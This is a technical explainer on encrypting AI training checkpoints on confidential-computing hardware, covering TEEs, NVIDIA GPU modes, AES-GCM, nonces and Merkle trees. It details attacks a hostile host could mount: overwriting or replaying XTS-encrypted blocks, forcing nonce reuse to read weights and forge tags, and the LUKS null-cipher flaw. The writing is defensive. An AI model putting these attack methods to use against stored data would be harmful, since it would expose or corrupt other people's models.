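# Encrypted and tamper-resistant checkpoints for AI training on trusted hardware

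## Training checkpoints and trusted hardware

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning job's state, with everything needed to resume from that point if the contents of memory are lost. Large models train for weeks or months across many machines, and in a large enough group, machines fail often. Training programs therefore save checkpoints at regular intervals. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for this work, says the usual interval is 15 to 30 minutes.

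A company that trains a model on rented servers has to consider whether it can trust the people who run them. An administrator of an ordinary server can read the memory of any running program, including the weights of a large model, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Trusted hardware can run a job in an isolated environment that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Some processors have this feature, as do some GPUs since NVIDIA's Hopper generation.

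Checkpointing creates a gap in the protection that trusted hardware provides. The job's state stays inside the isolated environment during training, but every half hour or so the job writes all of it to storage that somebody else controls. Encrypting the file keeps its contents private, but doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the newest file and leaving last week's in its place.

### What a checkpoint holds

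A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts a little at each step. The weights alone are enough to use the model but not to continue training it.

The largest missing piece is the optimizer state. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients (the computed directions in which each weight should move) into changes to the weights. The common choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (momentum) and one of their squares (variance), and uses both to set the size of the next change. A job that restarts with both averages at zero makes changes of the wrong size for a while, which wastes progress and can make training unstable.

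The rest of the checkpoint takes up almost no disk space. It includes the job's position in the training data, without which the resumed run would repeat some documents and skip others. It also includes the step count, because the learning rate usually depends on it, and the state of the random-number generators, which determine things like the order of examples. Without that state, the resumed run diverges from the run that would have happened with no crash. These items need the same protection as the weights, because someone who could edit only the data position could make a job train on the same documents again and again.

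For a model with 70 billion weights, NVIDIA gives this breakdown:

| Part | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 130 GB |
| Optimizer momentum and variance (32-bit) | 4 + 4 | 521 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 130 GB |
| Total | 12 | 782 GB |

Seventy billion times 12 bytes is 840 billion bytes, or 840 decimal GB. NVIDIA, like many engineers, counts in binary units (GiB, 1,073,741,824 bytes each) but labels them GB. In those units, which are used here, the total is about 782 GB. Two thirds of that is optimizer state, so a checkpoint is far bigger than the model that eventually ships. The gradients are arguably optional, because a job that saves just after a weight update will compute new ones from the next batch. Leaving them out reduces the total to about 652 GB. Some set-ups keep an extra 32-bit copy of the weights, which adds about 261 GB.

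This 70-billion-weight model will be the example throughout. It trains on 64 GPUs, with the full 782 GB spread evenly across them. Each GPU holds about 12 GB of state and writes it to one file, called a shard. A separate, small file, the manifest, lists the 64 shards that make up a checkpoint. Each machine has eight GPUs, so each of the eight machines saves roughly 98 GB per checkpoint.

### Hashes, tags, nonces and trees

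The trusted hardware and the protected file both rely on a few cryptographic tools, and it helps to have them in hand first.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. So anyone who keeps the hash of a 12 GB shard in a safe place can check the shard later by hashing it again. The hash needs a safe place because computing it requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the shard and its stored hash can compute a new one.

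An authentication tag fixes that weakness. It is also a short string, usually 16 bytes, but computing it requires a secret key as well as the data, so an attacker without the key cannot make a valid tag for altered data. Authenticated encryption produces the ciphertext and the tag together. The most common form is AES-GCM, which NVIDIA's GPUs also use. Whoever decrypts the data first recomputes the tag and discards the data if the result doesn't match the original tag.

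AES-GCM needs one more input, a nonce: a 96-bit value that must never repeat under the same key. (NVIDIA's documents call it an initialization vector, or IV.) The reason is easy to see in symbols. Key and nonce together generate a stream of random-looking bits S, and encryption combines the plaintext P with that stream bit by bit, C = P ⊕ S. If two messages share a key and a nonce they also share S, and an eavesdropper can compute

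C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Combining two ciphertexts encrypted with the same key and nonce cancels the secret stream and leaves the difference between the two plaintexts. A repeated nonce also reveals enough about the key for an attacker to forge authentication tags. The nonce can be public, so a simple counter works as long as it never goes backwards.

A Merkle tree reduces many pieces of data to one hash. In the running example, hashing each of the 64 shards gives 64 hashes. Joining these in pairs and hashing each pair leaves 32, and after six rounds of pairing a single hash remains, called the root. Changing one byte in any shard changes the root, so keeping the 32-byte root safe is enough to check all 782 GB. A machine can also check one shard without reading the other 63, using six other hashes, one from each level below the root, which total 192 bytes.

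### Environments closed to the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. The most relevant kind for training is the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer that runs as a TEE. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory. The hypervisor, the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines, can still pause or kill the virtual machine, but if it reads the private memory, it gets ciphertext.

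NVIDIA's GPUs join this arrangement through a confidential-computing mode, which only works alongside a CPU that has TDX or SEV. The mode sets aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region that the host cannot reach. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this region takes up around 90% of the memory. The mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers read all 16 MB of register space on an H100 with the mode on, 99.78% of the fields came back as zero. About a thousand still returned values, and there is no public documentation of what those fields do.

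The GPU's own memory holds plaintext. A GPU has to compute on unencrypted values, and its memory sits in the same package as the processor, so NVIDIA protects that memory with access control instead of encryption. Reading the memory directly would require opening the package and probing its internal wiring, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

Attestation lets the job's owner tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. Without it, these protections are of little use. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into every GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware (hashes of the code it has loaded) to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. A verifier program follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has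 been revoked, and compares each measurement with NVIDIA's reference values. The CPU supplies a similar signed statement about the virtual machine. On Blackwell systems, according to NVIDIA, a remote service checks both sets of evidence together before the owner sends any secrets, such as the key to a model.

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running known firmware, but not that the firmware is free of bugs. The owner also has to trust NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD, almost completely.

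### One tensor on its way to disk

When the job in the running example starts a save, one of the tensors it must save is a slice of the optimizer's variance values on GPU 17. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and training programs keep their data in tensors.

The tensor starts as plaintext in the GPU's protected memory, and the training program copies it to the CPU side over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards. An attacker with access to the machine can attach an analyser to that bus and record the traffic, so a copy engine on the GPU encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM before it leaves. The key comes from an exchange between the GPU and NVIDIA's driver when the virtual machine started. The ciphertext goes into a bounce buffer, which is ordinary shared memory that the GPU, the confidential virtual machine and the host can all read. The buffer is needed because outside devices, including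 the GPU, cannot access the virtual machine's private memory.

Software inside the virtual machine then copies the ciphertext into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts the tensor, which the CPU's memory encryption protects from then on. Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this route because CUDA, NVIDIA's programming layer, is closed-source. They intercepted CUDA's calls and saw it fetch the copy engines' keys, but they could not see everything it did with them.

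Replaying an old message on the bus does not work. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that each end keeps its own count of messages and uses the count as the nonce. When a recorded message is replayed, the receiver's count has already advanced, so the authentication tag does not match and decryption fails.

When the program writes its file, the bytes leave through another unprotected buffer, because a disk or network card is also an outside device. This time no hardware encrypts them, so software in the virtual machine has to, typically with TLS for network connections and LUKS, the Linux disk-encryption system, for disks. Without that encryption, GPU 17's tensor reaches the host's memory and then the host's disk unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists network and storage security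 among the risks outside its design and leaves both to the application.

| Where the tensor is | What protects it | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Access control; the data is plaintext | Until the GPU resets and wipes its memory |
| Bounce buffer | AES-GCM under a session key | Until the virtual machine stops or the GPU resets |
| Private memory of the virtual machine | CPU memory encryption | Until the virtual machine stops |
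| Disk or remote storage | Whatever the software applied before writing | As long as the file and its key exist |

Hardware protection ends between the third row and the fourth. The job has to encrypt the tensor again for the checkpoint, even though the bounce buffer already holds an encrypted copy, because the session key for that copy lasts only until the GPU resets or the virtual machine shuts down. Those are the events a checkpoint is meant to survive. The saved file therefore needs a key that outlives the machine that wrote it, and somebody has to decide where to keep that key and who can have it.

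Message counters have the same limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur list data rollback and replay among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode covers, and it does cover them on the bus. But the counters are lost with the virtual machine, and nothing in the GPU lets a restarted job check whether a checkpoint file is recent or months old.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The GPU generation determines how much of the data's path inside the machine is encrypted. In every generation so far, software has had to handle encryption between the machine and the disk.

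NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on Hopper, the GPU generation of the H100 and H200. It began with one GPU per confidential virtual machine and later added Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs in a machine to a single confidential virtual machine. In both modes, traffic between CPU and GPU goes through encrypted bounce buffers. Traffic between GPUs runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and is unencrypted on Hopper. The GPUs constantly exchange weights and gradients over these links during training, so a job on eight Hopper GPUs stays confidential only if nobody taps the links.

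The eight-GPU mode also cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine runs. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that once a copy engine has used up its nonces, transfers fail and the application crashes. The virtual machine must be restarted before that happens, so a long training job has to save a checkpoint and resume from it. According to the same notes, confidential mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. GPU data bound for the network therefore has to pass through the virtual machine.

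Blackwell adds encryption circuits to NVLink. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they run at close to the speed of the unencrypted link. In August 2025 NVIDIA's software still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the same thread later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590, and NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink on its B200 and B300 machines. The running example would therefore use eight confidential virtual machines with eight GPUs each. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software require all GPUs in a multi-GPU machine to be assigned to the same confidential virtual machine.

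On paper, Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, let a GPU authenticate itself to the CPU and then use the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted bus. Adoption has been slow. Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for driver 590, report that Hopper and Blackwell both still used bounce buffers, and that the first pieces of Linux support arrived with kernel 6.19 in February 2026. NVIDIA's own benchmark of a B300, with the newer driver 595, ran on host kernel 6.17, so it presumably used bounce buffers as well. Direct access would remove one copy and one round of software encryption from each save, but it would not change the write to disk.

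NVIDIA (2026) presented Vera Rubin, the current generation of its platform, in January, and suppliers were building it in volume by the middle of the year, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. Its main system, the NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA describes as a unified security domain. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus between them. The running example would fit in one such rack with eight GPUs to spare, and all traffic between its GPUs would be encrypted.

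NVIDIA also began offering confidential computing without virtual machines on 21 October 2026, according to a Chinese news item, Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). With this option, called Confidential Bare Metal, an AI lab operates and verifies dedicated servers itself, while the company that houses them stays outside the trusted boundary. Because the lab controls the host software, one large source of risk is removed. Storage run by the hosting company would still be outside the boundary, so checkpoints kept there would need the same protection as before.

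### What published analysis found exposed

The claims above come mostly from the manufacturer. The most detailed outside check is by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who instrumented the open parts of NVIDIA's software and monitored the bus traffic between an AMD confidential virtual machine and a single H100. They identified six data paths and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

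The clearest leak is in the path that carries commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor. Commands travel through queues in shared memory. Their contents are encrypted, but the queue metadata is readable: memory addresses, sequence numbers, and the pointers that mark which entry comes next. The queues are also easy to find. Their table of addresses begins with its own address, so an attacker on the host can scan memory for a page whose first entry matches its own location. The attacker can then use the table to follow which commands are active, and may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers, but would still need the key to forge one.

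Other paths leak less. In 4,394 timed transfers between the driver and the control processor, blocks of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than blocks of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could guess a block's size from its timing. The commands that wipe GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signals that report a finished wipe are neither. Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically, starts up through a command channel with similar gaps. Memory fault reports reveal only a pointer that moves when a fault occurs. The researchers mark both secrecy and integrity as unknown for the sixth path, CUDA's own, which the tensor from GPU 17 took.

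This is fairly reassuring for checkpoints, since nobody in the study recovered a tensor or changed one undetected. The leaks mostly reveal the timing of activity, and an attacker who controls the storage already knows when a save happens because 98 GB arrives from each machine. Gu and colleagues write in their slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Reordered or dropped commands are more worrying because a training job might in theory continue with damaged state, though the study doesn't demonstrate this. The study also used one GPU and driver versions 550 and 570, so Blackwell and Rubin may be more or less secure than its results suggest.

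### The attacker, and what the checkpoint needs

The attacker here is a dishonest administrator at the company that runs the machines, or an intruder with the same access. They control the host operating system, the hypervisor, the network and all storage. They can read, change, copy, swap and delete any stored file, keep every old version, and start several virtual machines from the same files.

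The attacker can also crash any machine at any time. TEEs do not guarantee availability, and both NVIDIA and the academic studies exclude denial of service from their threat models. A crash is more useful to an attacker here than in most settings, where it is only a nuisance, because it forces the job to load a checkpoint at a time the attacker chooses, from files the attacker supplies.

In this threat model, attackers cannot break the cryptography or get inside the chips. The assumption about the chips is optimistic. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers and reports on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, which require firmware and microcode updates to mitigate, and there are also physical attacks on TEEs. It is still the right starting point, because a checkpoint can fail in many ways even when the chips work perfectly.

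Consider a complete set of 64 shards from last Tuesday, properly encrypted, unaltered, and written by the right job. Every tag verifies. If the job had reached Friday before the crash, loading that set silently discards three days of training. Secrecy and integrity both held, and the job still went wrong, which is why the requirements have to be stated one at a time:

- Secrecy: nobody can learn the state from the stored files except the job itself and the people its owner authorises.
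- Integrity: any change to the stored bytes comes to light before the job uses them.
- Correct identity: the shards that a job loads belong to that job, to one and the same step, and each to its proper place among the 64.
- Freshness: the state that loads is the latest one the job committed, unless the owner has deliberately permitted a return to an earlier one.
- Controlled decryption: the key reaches only an environment whose attestation meets the owner's policy.
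- Sound contents: the state was healthy when the job saved it, with no numerical corruption and no tampering through the training data or code.
- Availability: when the job has to restart, it can obtain a usable checkpoint and the key to it.

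## Encrypting a checkpoint and detecting changes

The easiest way to protect a checkpoint in a confidential virtual machine is to let Linux encrypt the disk. The training program writes ordinary files, and dm-crypt, the part of the kernel that LUKS relies on, encrypts each sector before it reaches the disk. Somebody who copies the disk then cannot read the weights. But LUKS normally uses a cipher mode called AES-XTS, which has no authentication tag. After a crash, the virtual machine therefore decrypts whatever bytes are on the disk, even if an attacker put them there, and passes the result to the training job.

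### Tampering with an XTS-encrypted disk

XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time. For block j of sector N, Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, define it as

C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E_K′(N) · α^j.

E is the AES cipher, K and K′ are two secret keys, and α is a fixed constant that gives each of the 256 blocks in a 4 KiB sector its own mask T. The mask depends on the block's place on the disk, so a block that the attacker moves elsewhere decrypts to noise. A block's ciphertext does not depend on its neighbours or on when the job wrote it.

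Overwriting 16 bytes of ciphertext therefore replaces 16 bytes of plaintext with random-looking data and leaves the rest of the file intact. If those bytes hold 16-bit weights, the edit changes eight of them. In the common bfloat16 format, about half of all bit patterns represent magnitudes of 2 or more, while a trained weight is usually a small fraction of 1. A few such edits could cripple a layer, and the file would still load without an error.

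An attacker who keeps old copies of encrypted blocks can make more precise changes. Jobs usually delete old checkpoints and the disk reuses the space, so a new checkpoint may occupy the same sectors as an earlier one. If the attacker writes an old block back to its original location, it decrypts to exactly its old contents. If that block holds the job's position in the training data, the job resumes with the current weights but an earlier position.

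Someone who compares two saves can also see which 16-byte blocks changed between them, because the same plaintext in the same place always gives the same ciphertext. If a job trains a few layers and freezes the rest, the comparison shows which layers were frozen. Virtual disks make the problem worse because their snapshots preserve data that the job has since overwritten, according to *Rethinking Block Storage Encryption with Virtual Disks* (2022). A random value for each sector would hide the repeats, but storing it would take extra space.

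XTS is well suited to its usual job of protecting data on a stolen laptop or drive. Brož and Sedláček note that the attacker in this threat model gets a single snapshot of the disk, whereas someone with access to cloud storage can return repeatedly and change the data. They also describe a subtler attack that can set a block to any chosen value, but plain overwriting is a much bigger worry because the subtler attack depends on a coincidence between two blocks that has a probability of about 2⁻⁵³ for 1 TiB of data.

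Other modes without authentication can be worse. FastFreeze, a tool that checkpoints running containers, encrypts with AES-256-CBC. Flipping one bit in a CBC ciphertext block scrambles that block when decrypted and flips the same bit in the next block. An attacker who can guess the file layout could reverse the sign of a chosen weight, though this would also garble eight weights in the preceding block.

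### How AES-GCM produces and checks a tag

AES-GCM prevents all of these edits except the return of old data, and the details explain both its limits and the ways it can fail. The rules come from Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a standard of the US institute NIST. Encryption takes a secret key, a 96-bit nonce, the plaintext and some associated data. Associated data is information that stays readable but that the tag also covers, such as a file's place in a larger set. The steps are:

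1. Encrypt a block of zeros under the key. The result, H, is the same for every message under that key, and it has to stay secret.
2. Attach a 32-bit counter to the nonce. Set aside the counter value 1 for the tag.
3. Starting from counter value 2, encrypt each successive value and combine the results with the plaintext, 16 bytes at a time. This gives the ciphertext.
4. Split the associated data, the ciphertext and a record of their lengths into 16-byte blocks X₁ to X_m, and compute X₁·H^m ⊕ X₂·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H. The multiplication is a special kind that always gives a 16-byte result.
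5. Combine that sum with the encryption of the counter block from step 2. The result is the tag.

A program that loads the data recomputes the tag using the associated data it expects. If the tags do not match, the standard permits only one output, an error code called FAIL.

For a 4 MiB message with a full 128-bit tag, the chance that one blind forgery succeeds is at most about 2⁻¹¹⁰. Longer messages and earlier forgery attempts improve the attacker's odds somewhat. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) makes this point in asking for stricter limits. NIST is revising the standard, and its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) confirmed that it will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. Checkpoints have no reason to use short tags because a full 16-byte tag is negligible compared with the size of the data.

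### Chunks, and what happens between them

The 32-bit counter limits how much data can be encrypted with one nonce. It has about 4.3 billion values, each used to encrypt 16 bytes, so the limit is 64 GiB minus 32 bytes. The full 782 GB checkpoint in the running example exceeds this limit, but a single 12 GB shard would fit.

It still makes sense to split the shard into chunks. The tag covers the whole message, so a program restoring one long message must either hold back all 12 GB until the check finishes or start using unverified data. One damaged byte would make the whole shard unusable, and a program that needed a single tensor would have to read the whole shard. With 4 MiB chunks, each shard becomes 3,128 separate messages and the checkpoint about 200,000. Each chunk needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which adds less than 6 MB to the checkpoint.

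Splitting the shard into chunks creates a new weakness, because each tag protects only its own chunk. An attacker can swap chunks 5 and 6, moving weights from one part of a layer to another. The chunks are the same length, and both tags still verify. The attacker can also remove a chunk from the middle or repeat one. The simplest attack is to cut the file off at a chunk boundary, since a program that reads until the end of the file will accept the shorter version as complete.

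One remedy is to put each chunk's position and the total number of chunks in its associated data. When the loading program reads chunk 6 of 3,128, it checks the tag against those numbers, so the check fails if chunk 5 has been put in its place. Without the total or a marker on the last chunk, an attacker could still remove chunks from the end without being detected. Even with these numbers, an attacker could replace chunk 6 with chunk 6 from an earlier checkpoint encrypted under the same key.

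With chained tags, each chunk's associated data includes the previous chunk's tag. Moving or dropping a chunk breaks the chain, but detecting truncation again requires an end marker. The program must also write chunks in order and check every earlier chunk before it can trust a later one. This is acceptable for a log that grows one entry at a time but awkward for a checkpoint, which many processor cores should handle in parallel.

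A Merkle tree over the chunks avoids the wait. For 200,000 chunks the tree has 18 levels of pairing, so a program can check any one chunk with 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, plus the root. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree for files that a program writes once, and chained tags for logs. *SciCheck* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to prove that a training run took place. The researcher hashes the checkpoints from each pass over the data into a tree and records the root on a public ledger. A verifier later checks randomly drawn checkpoints against that root, then restores them and repeats part of the training.

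The most direct remedy is a manifest that lists every chunk's tag in order and has its own tag or signature. The list takes 3.2 MB for the whole checkpoint. Anyone who has the key can construct two different chunks with the same GCM tag, so a manifest that must also detect changes by insiders needs cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256.

| Remedy | Catches moved or missing chunks | Catches truncation | Allows a check of one chunk |
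|---|---|---|---|
| Position in associated data | Yes | Only with a total or end marker | Yes |
| Chained tags | Yes | Only with an end marker | No, needs all earlier chunks |
| Merkle tree | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 18 hashes |
| Authenticated manifest | Yes | Yes | Yes, after loading the list |

A sensible design for the running example would combine these remedies by putting the position and total in each chunk's associated data and listing a hash of each of the 64 shards in the manifest. The chunks then allow fast, parallel checks, and the manifest, a few kilobytes long, specifies which shards belong together.

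### Running out of nonces

Two approved methods keep nonces from repeating under one key. The simpler method is to pick 96 random bits for each nonce. The chance that at least two of n random nonces match is roughly n²/2⁹⁷. Dworkin's standard requires this chance to be at most 2⁻³², so it limits a key to 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion), where the chance is 2⁻³³.

At 200,000 chunks per checkpoint and 48 checkpoints a day, the running example uses 9.6 million nonces a day and reaches the limit after about 450 days. Saving every 15 minutes halves that time. Few training runs last that long, but the limit applies to all machines and jobs that share a key, so ten such jobs would reach it in about 45 days.

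Chunk size matters even more. If a disk-encryption layer used AES-GCM with random nonces on 4 KiB sectors, each checkpoint would need 205 million nonces, and the key would reach its limit after 21 checkpoints, or less than 11 hours.

The other approved way to make a nonce is to combine a device identifier with a counter that goes up with every message. NIST suggests 32 bits for the identifier and 64 bits for the counter. If each of the 64 writers in the running example had its own identifier, no two of them would produce the same nonce, and the 2³² limit would no longer apply. *Hazel* (2025), a design for storage pools that many machines share, has each machine lease its own range of counter values so that the machines don't have to coordinate on every write.

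NIST is also planning a larger version of the mode, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and a proposed limit of 2⁶⁴ messages per key. Random nonces would then practically never run out, but in June 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on wGCM's parameters.

### Why a restart can repeat nonces

Restoring a checkpoint returns a program to an earlier state, so a nonce counter saved in the checkpoint also returns to an earlier value.

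Suppose the nonce counter for shard 17 is at 1,000,000 when the job copies its state, including the counter, for the noon checkpoint. The job then encrypts the shard's 3,128 chunks with nonces 1,000,000 to 1,003,127. At 12:20 the machine crashes, and the job resumes from the noon checkpoint with its counter back at 1,000,000. At the next save, it encrypts new weights with the same 3,128 nonces, even though nobody has attacked the system and the job loaded the right file.

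The attacker, who has both versions of shard 17, can XOR them to cancel the secret stream and get P₁ ⊕ P₂. Most weights hardly change between two checkpoints half an hour apart, so their leading bits cancel too. The attacker learns which values changed and roughly how much, but not the values themselves.

Reusing nonces lets an attacker who already knows one of the plaintexts recover the other. In a checkpoint saved before the first training step, the optimizer state is all zeros, and XORing data with zeros leaves it unchanged. If a later checkpoint repeats those nonces, the attacker can read its optimizer state, which makes up two thirds of the file. When the job is fine-tuning a public model, the attacker also knows the starting weights and can recover the new ones. The attacker can force this reuse by crashing the job just after its first save.

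A repeated nonce also destroys the protection against tampering. Each tag is the step 4 sum plus a mask that depends only on the key and nonce. When two messages share both, the masks cancel:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = sum₁(H) ⊕ sum₂(H).

H is the only unknown in this equation. For 4 MiB chunks, the equation is a polynomial of degree about 262,000, which a computer can solve to get a list of possible values for H. The attacker can use a second repeated nonce to identify the right one. Because H is the same for every message under the key, the attacker can then alter any chunk the job encrypted with that key and compute a valid tag. Flipping a bit of GCM ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so where the attacker knows the original contents, they can replace them with anything.

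Dworkin's standard addresses part of this problem by requiring that a loss of power never cause nonces to repeat. It suggests storing a counter value that is always ahead of the one in use. This works for a device with its own protected memory, but in this threat model the attacker controls the storage and can restore an older counter.

Random nonces avoid the problem only if they come from the processor's or operating system's own generator. A checkpoint also restores the random-number generators that training uses, so a program that drew its nonces from one of those would draw the same nonces again after a restart.

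Some designs put a restart number in the nonce, as Graphcore does for its AI chips, but that number must come from a trustworthy source. Another option is AES-GCM-SIV, which derives part of its encryption input from the message, so repeating a nonce reveals only whether two messages are identical. Researchers at the IRTF, an internet research body, suggest considering it whenever there is "the slightest doubt about nonce uniqueness". AES-GCM-SIV must process the data twice, so it encrypts at about two thirds of GCM's speed.

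The cleanest solution is probably to generate a new random key for each checkpoint. Nonces can then be derived from the shard and chunk numbers. The job encrypts the checkpoint key under a longer-lived key and stores the encrypted key with the file. Every save attempt needs a new key, even a retry after a failed save, because the weights may have changed in the meantime. Using a new key each time also stops an attacker from mixing in chunks from an older checkpoint, since those were encrypted under a different key.

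### Where to do the encryption

The same cipher can run at several points between the GPU and the disk. Encrypting closer to the GPU exposes the plaintext to less software. The encryption point also determines what the encrypting program can identify, since a training program can distinguish a shard from a manifest but a disk driver handles only numbered sectors.

| Where encryption happens | Where plaintext exists | Main drawback |
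|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Inside the accelerator only | Needs hardware support and a key that survives a reset |
| Training program | Also in the virtual machine's private memory | Every program needs its own code |
| File system in the virtual machine | Also in the virtual machine's kernel | Cannot tell which files form one checkpoint |
| Block device in the virtual machine | Also in the virtual machine's kernel | Works on sectors, usually without tags |
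| Storage service or drive | Also on the host or at the storage provider | No protection from the machine's owner |

Customers often get the bottom row when a cloud service advertises "encryption at rest". The provider receives plaintext and encrypts it with keys on its own side. Self-encrypting drives, the subject of *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (2026), have the same limitation. They protect data after someone removes the drive, but the host sends them plaintext.

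Linux can add the missing tags at the block-device level. Its dm-integrity component reserves space for a tag beside each sector, and together with dm-crypt it provides authenticated disk encryption, so reading an altered sector causes an error. But an old sector with its old tag still passes, as the comparison of disk protections in *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity* (2018) shows. An attacker could therefore assemble a checkpoint from sectors written on different days. Detecting this kind of replay requires some information in trusted storage outside the disk.

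Linux's dm-verity does catch such mixtures, because it checks every block against a Merkle tree with a single root. But it requires a read-only volume, so it suits the operating system image that a virtual machine boots from much better than a disk that receives 98 GB every half hour.

Disk encryption also depends on settings that the attacker can edit. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (October 2025) disclosed a flaw in eight confidential-computing systems. A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that names the cipher, and the permitted ciphers include a "null" cipher that returns data unchanged. An attacker with access to the disk could edit the header to select this cipher. The virtual machine would then unlock the disk with its normal passphrase, report no error and write its secrets, including any training checkpoint, in plaintext.

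Trail of Bits had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and seven of the eight projects had fixed it by the end of the month. The eighth, Confidential Containers, replied that the affected code was not in production use. Trail of Bits recommends copying the header into protected memory and checking an authentication tag over all of it before opening the disk. Without the copy, the attacker could change the header between the check and its use.

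For large training jobs, encrypting checkpoints in the training program looks like the best choice today. The program can bind each chunk to its place, and the plaintext stays inside the virtual machine. This approach also works with any kind of storage. Disk encryption is still useful as a layer underneath, for logs and temporary files.

### Encrypted container checkpoints

Tools outside the training program can also make checkpoints. Many jobs run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and the open-source tool CRIU can save a running container's entire memory. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025) extended CRIU to GPUs in *CRIUgpu*, using a feature of the GPU driver. CRIUgpu locks the GPU, copies its memory to the CPU's memory, and saves it with the rest of the container's memory in one snapshot. They tested it on training jobs, including one for an 8-billion-weight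 Llama model. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers, is adding a related feature for groups of containers. Its *KEP-5823* (2026) lists the feature as an early version in release 1.37.

These snapshots are more sensitive than ordinary checkpoints because they contain everything in memory, including passwords, access tokens and any encryption keys in use. They also contain any nonce counters, so restoring a snapshot can repeat nonces even if the programmer kept the counter out of the training checkpoint.

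Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues built encryption into CRIU in *Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems* (2024). Their version, CRIUsec, creates a random key for each checkpoint. It encrypts small records, such as the list of open files, with authenticated encryption and a separate tag for each record. It encrypts memory pages, which make up most of the data, with AES-XTS to avoid the extra space that a tag and nonce for every 4 KB page would take.

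To detect changes to the pages, CRIUsec computes a keyed hash of each page's address, process number and ciphertext, and combines all the hashes into one value with XOR. CRIU restores pages in a different order than it saved them, but this doesn't affect the result because XOR doesn't depend on order. Including the address lets CRIUsec detect if two pages have been swapped.

The small records are less well protected. CRIUsec reads a list of records until the file ends, and raises an error if the file ends in the middle of a record. Based on the researchers' description of the format, it would not detect a file cut exactly between two records, because every remaining tag would still be valid. A record count in the first entry would solve this.

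This work has since moved towards large training jobs. In an August 2025 talk, Stoyanov (2025) presented encrypted checkpoints for training on many machines, with CRIU coordinating the checkpoints across several containers.

### Encrypted tensor files

Training programs and model hubs often store weights in Safetensors, a file format with a readable header followed by raw numbers. The header gives each tensor's name, shape and location, so a program can load one tensor without reading the rest. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypts each tensor separately, with its own random key, nonce and tag, because encrypting the whole file would prevent this selective loading. It keeps the header in plaintext and protects it with a digital signature.

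The signed header is an authenticated manifest that lists every tensor's tag and position, so swapping two tensors or cutting the file short causes an error. The separate keys prevent a restart from repeating a nonce under an old key. The extra data is about 250 bytes per tensor. In tests on models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, saving took about 60% longer on average. In a detailed timing of one 300 MiB tensor, encryption accounted for a fifth of the extra time. Nearly all of the rest was spent copying memory, which better code could reduce.

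Zhu and colleagues designed the format for distributing finished models, and a training job would need stricter settings. Their loader treats a file without encryption fields as an ordinary Safetensors file, so an attacker could replace an encrypted checkpoint with their own unencrypted one, much as with the null cipher in LUKS. The job therefore has to refuse plaintext files. It should also have the signer's public key in advance, because the header contains the location of that key, and a forged header could point to the attacker's key instead.

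The format also lets users encrypt only some of the tensors to save time. Tensors left in plaintext have no tag in the header, so the signature doesn't protect their contents. Partial encryption would therefore be a mistake for a checkpoint on hostile storage.

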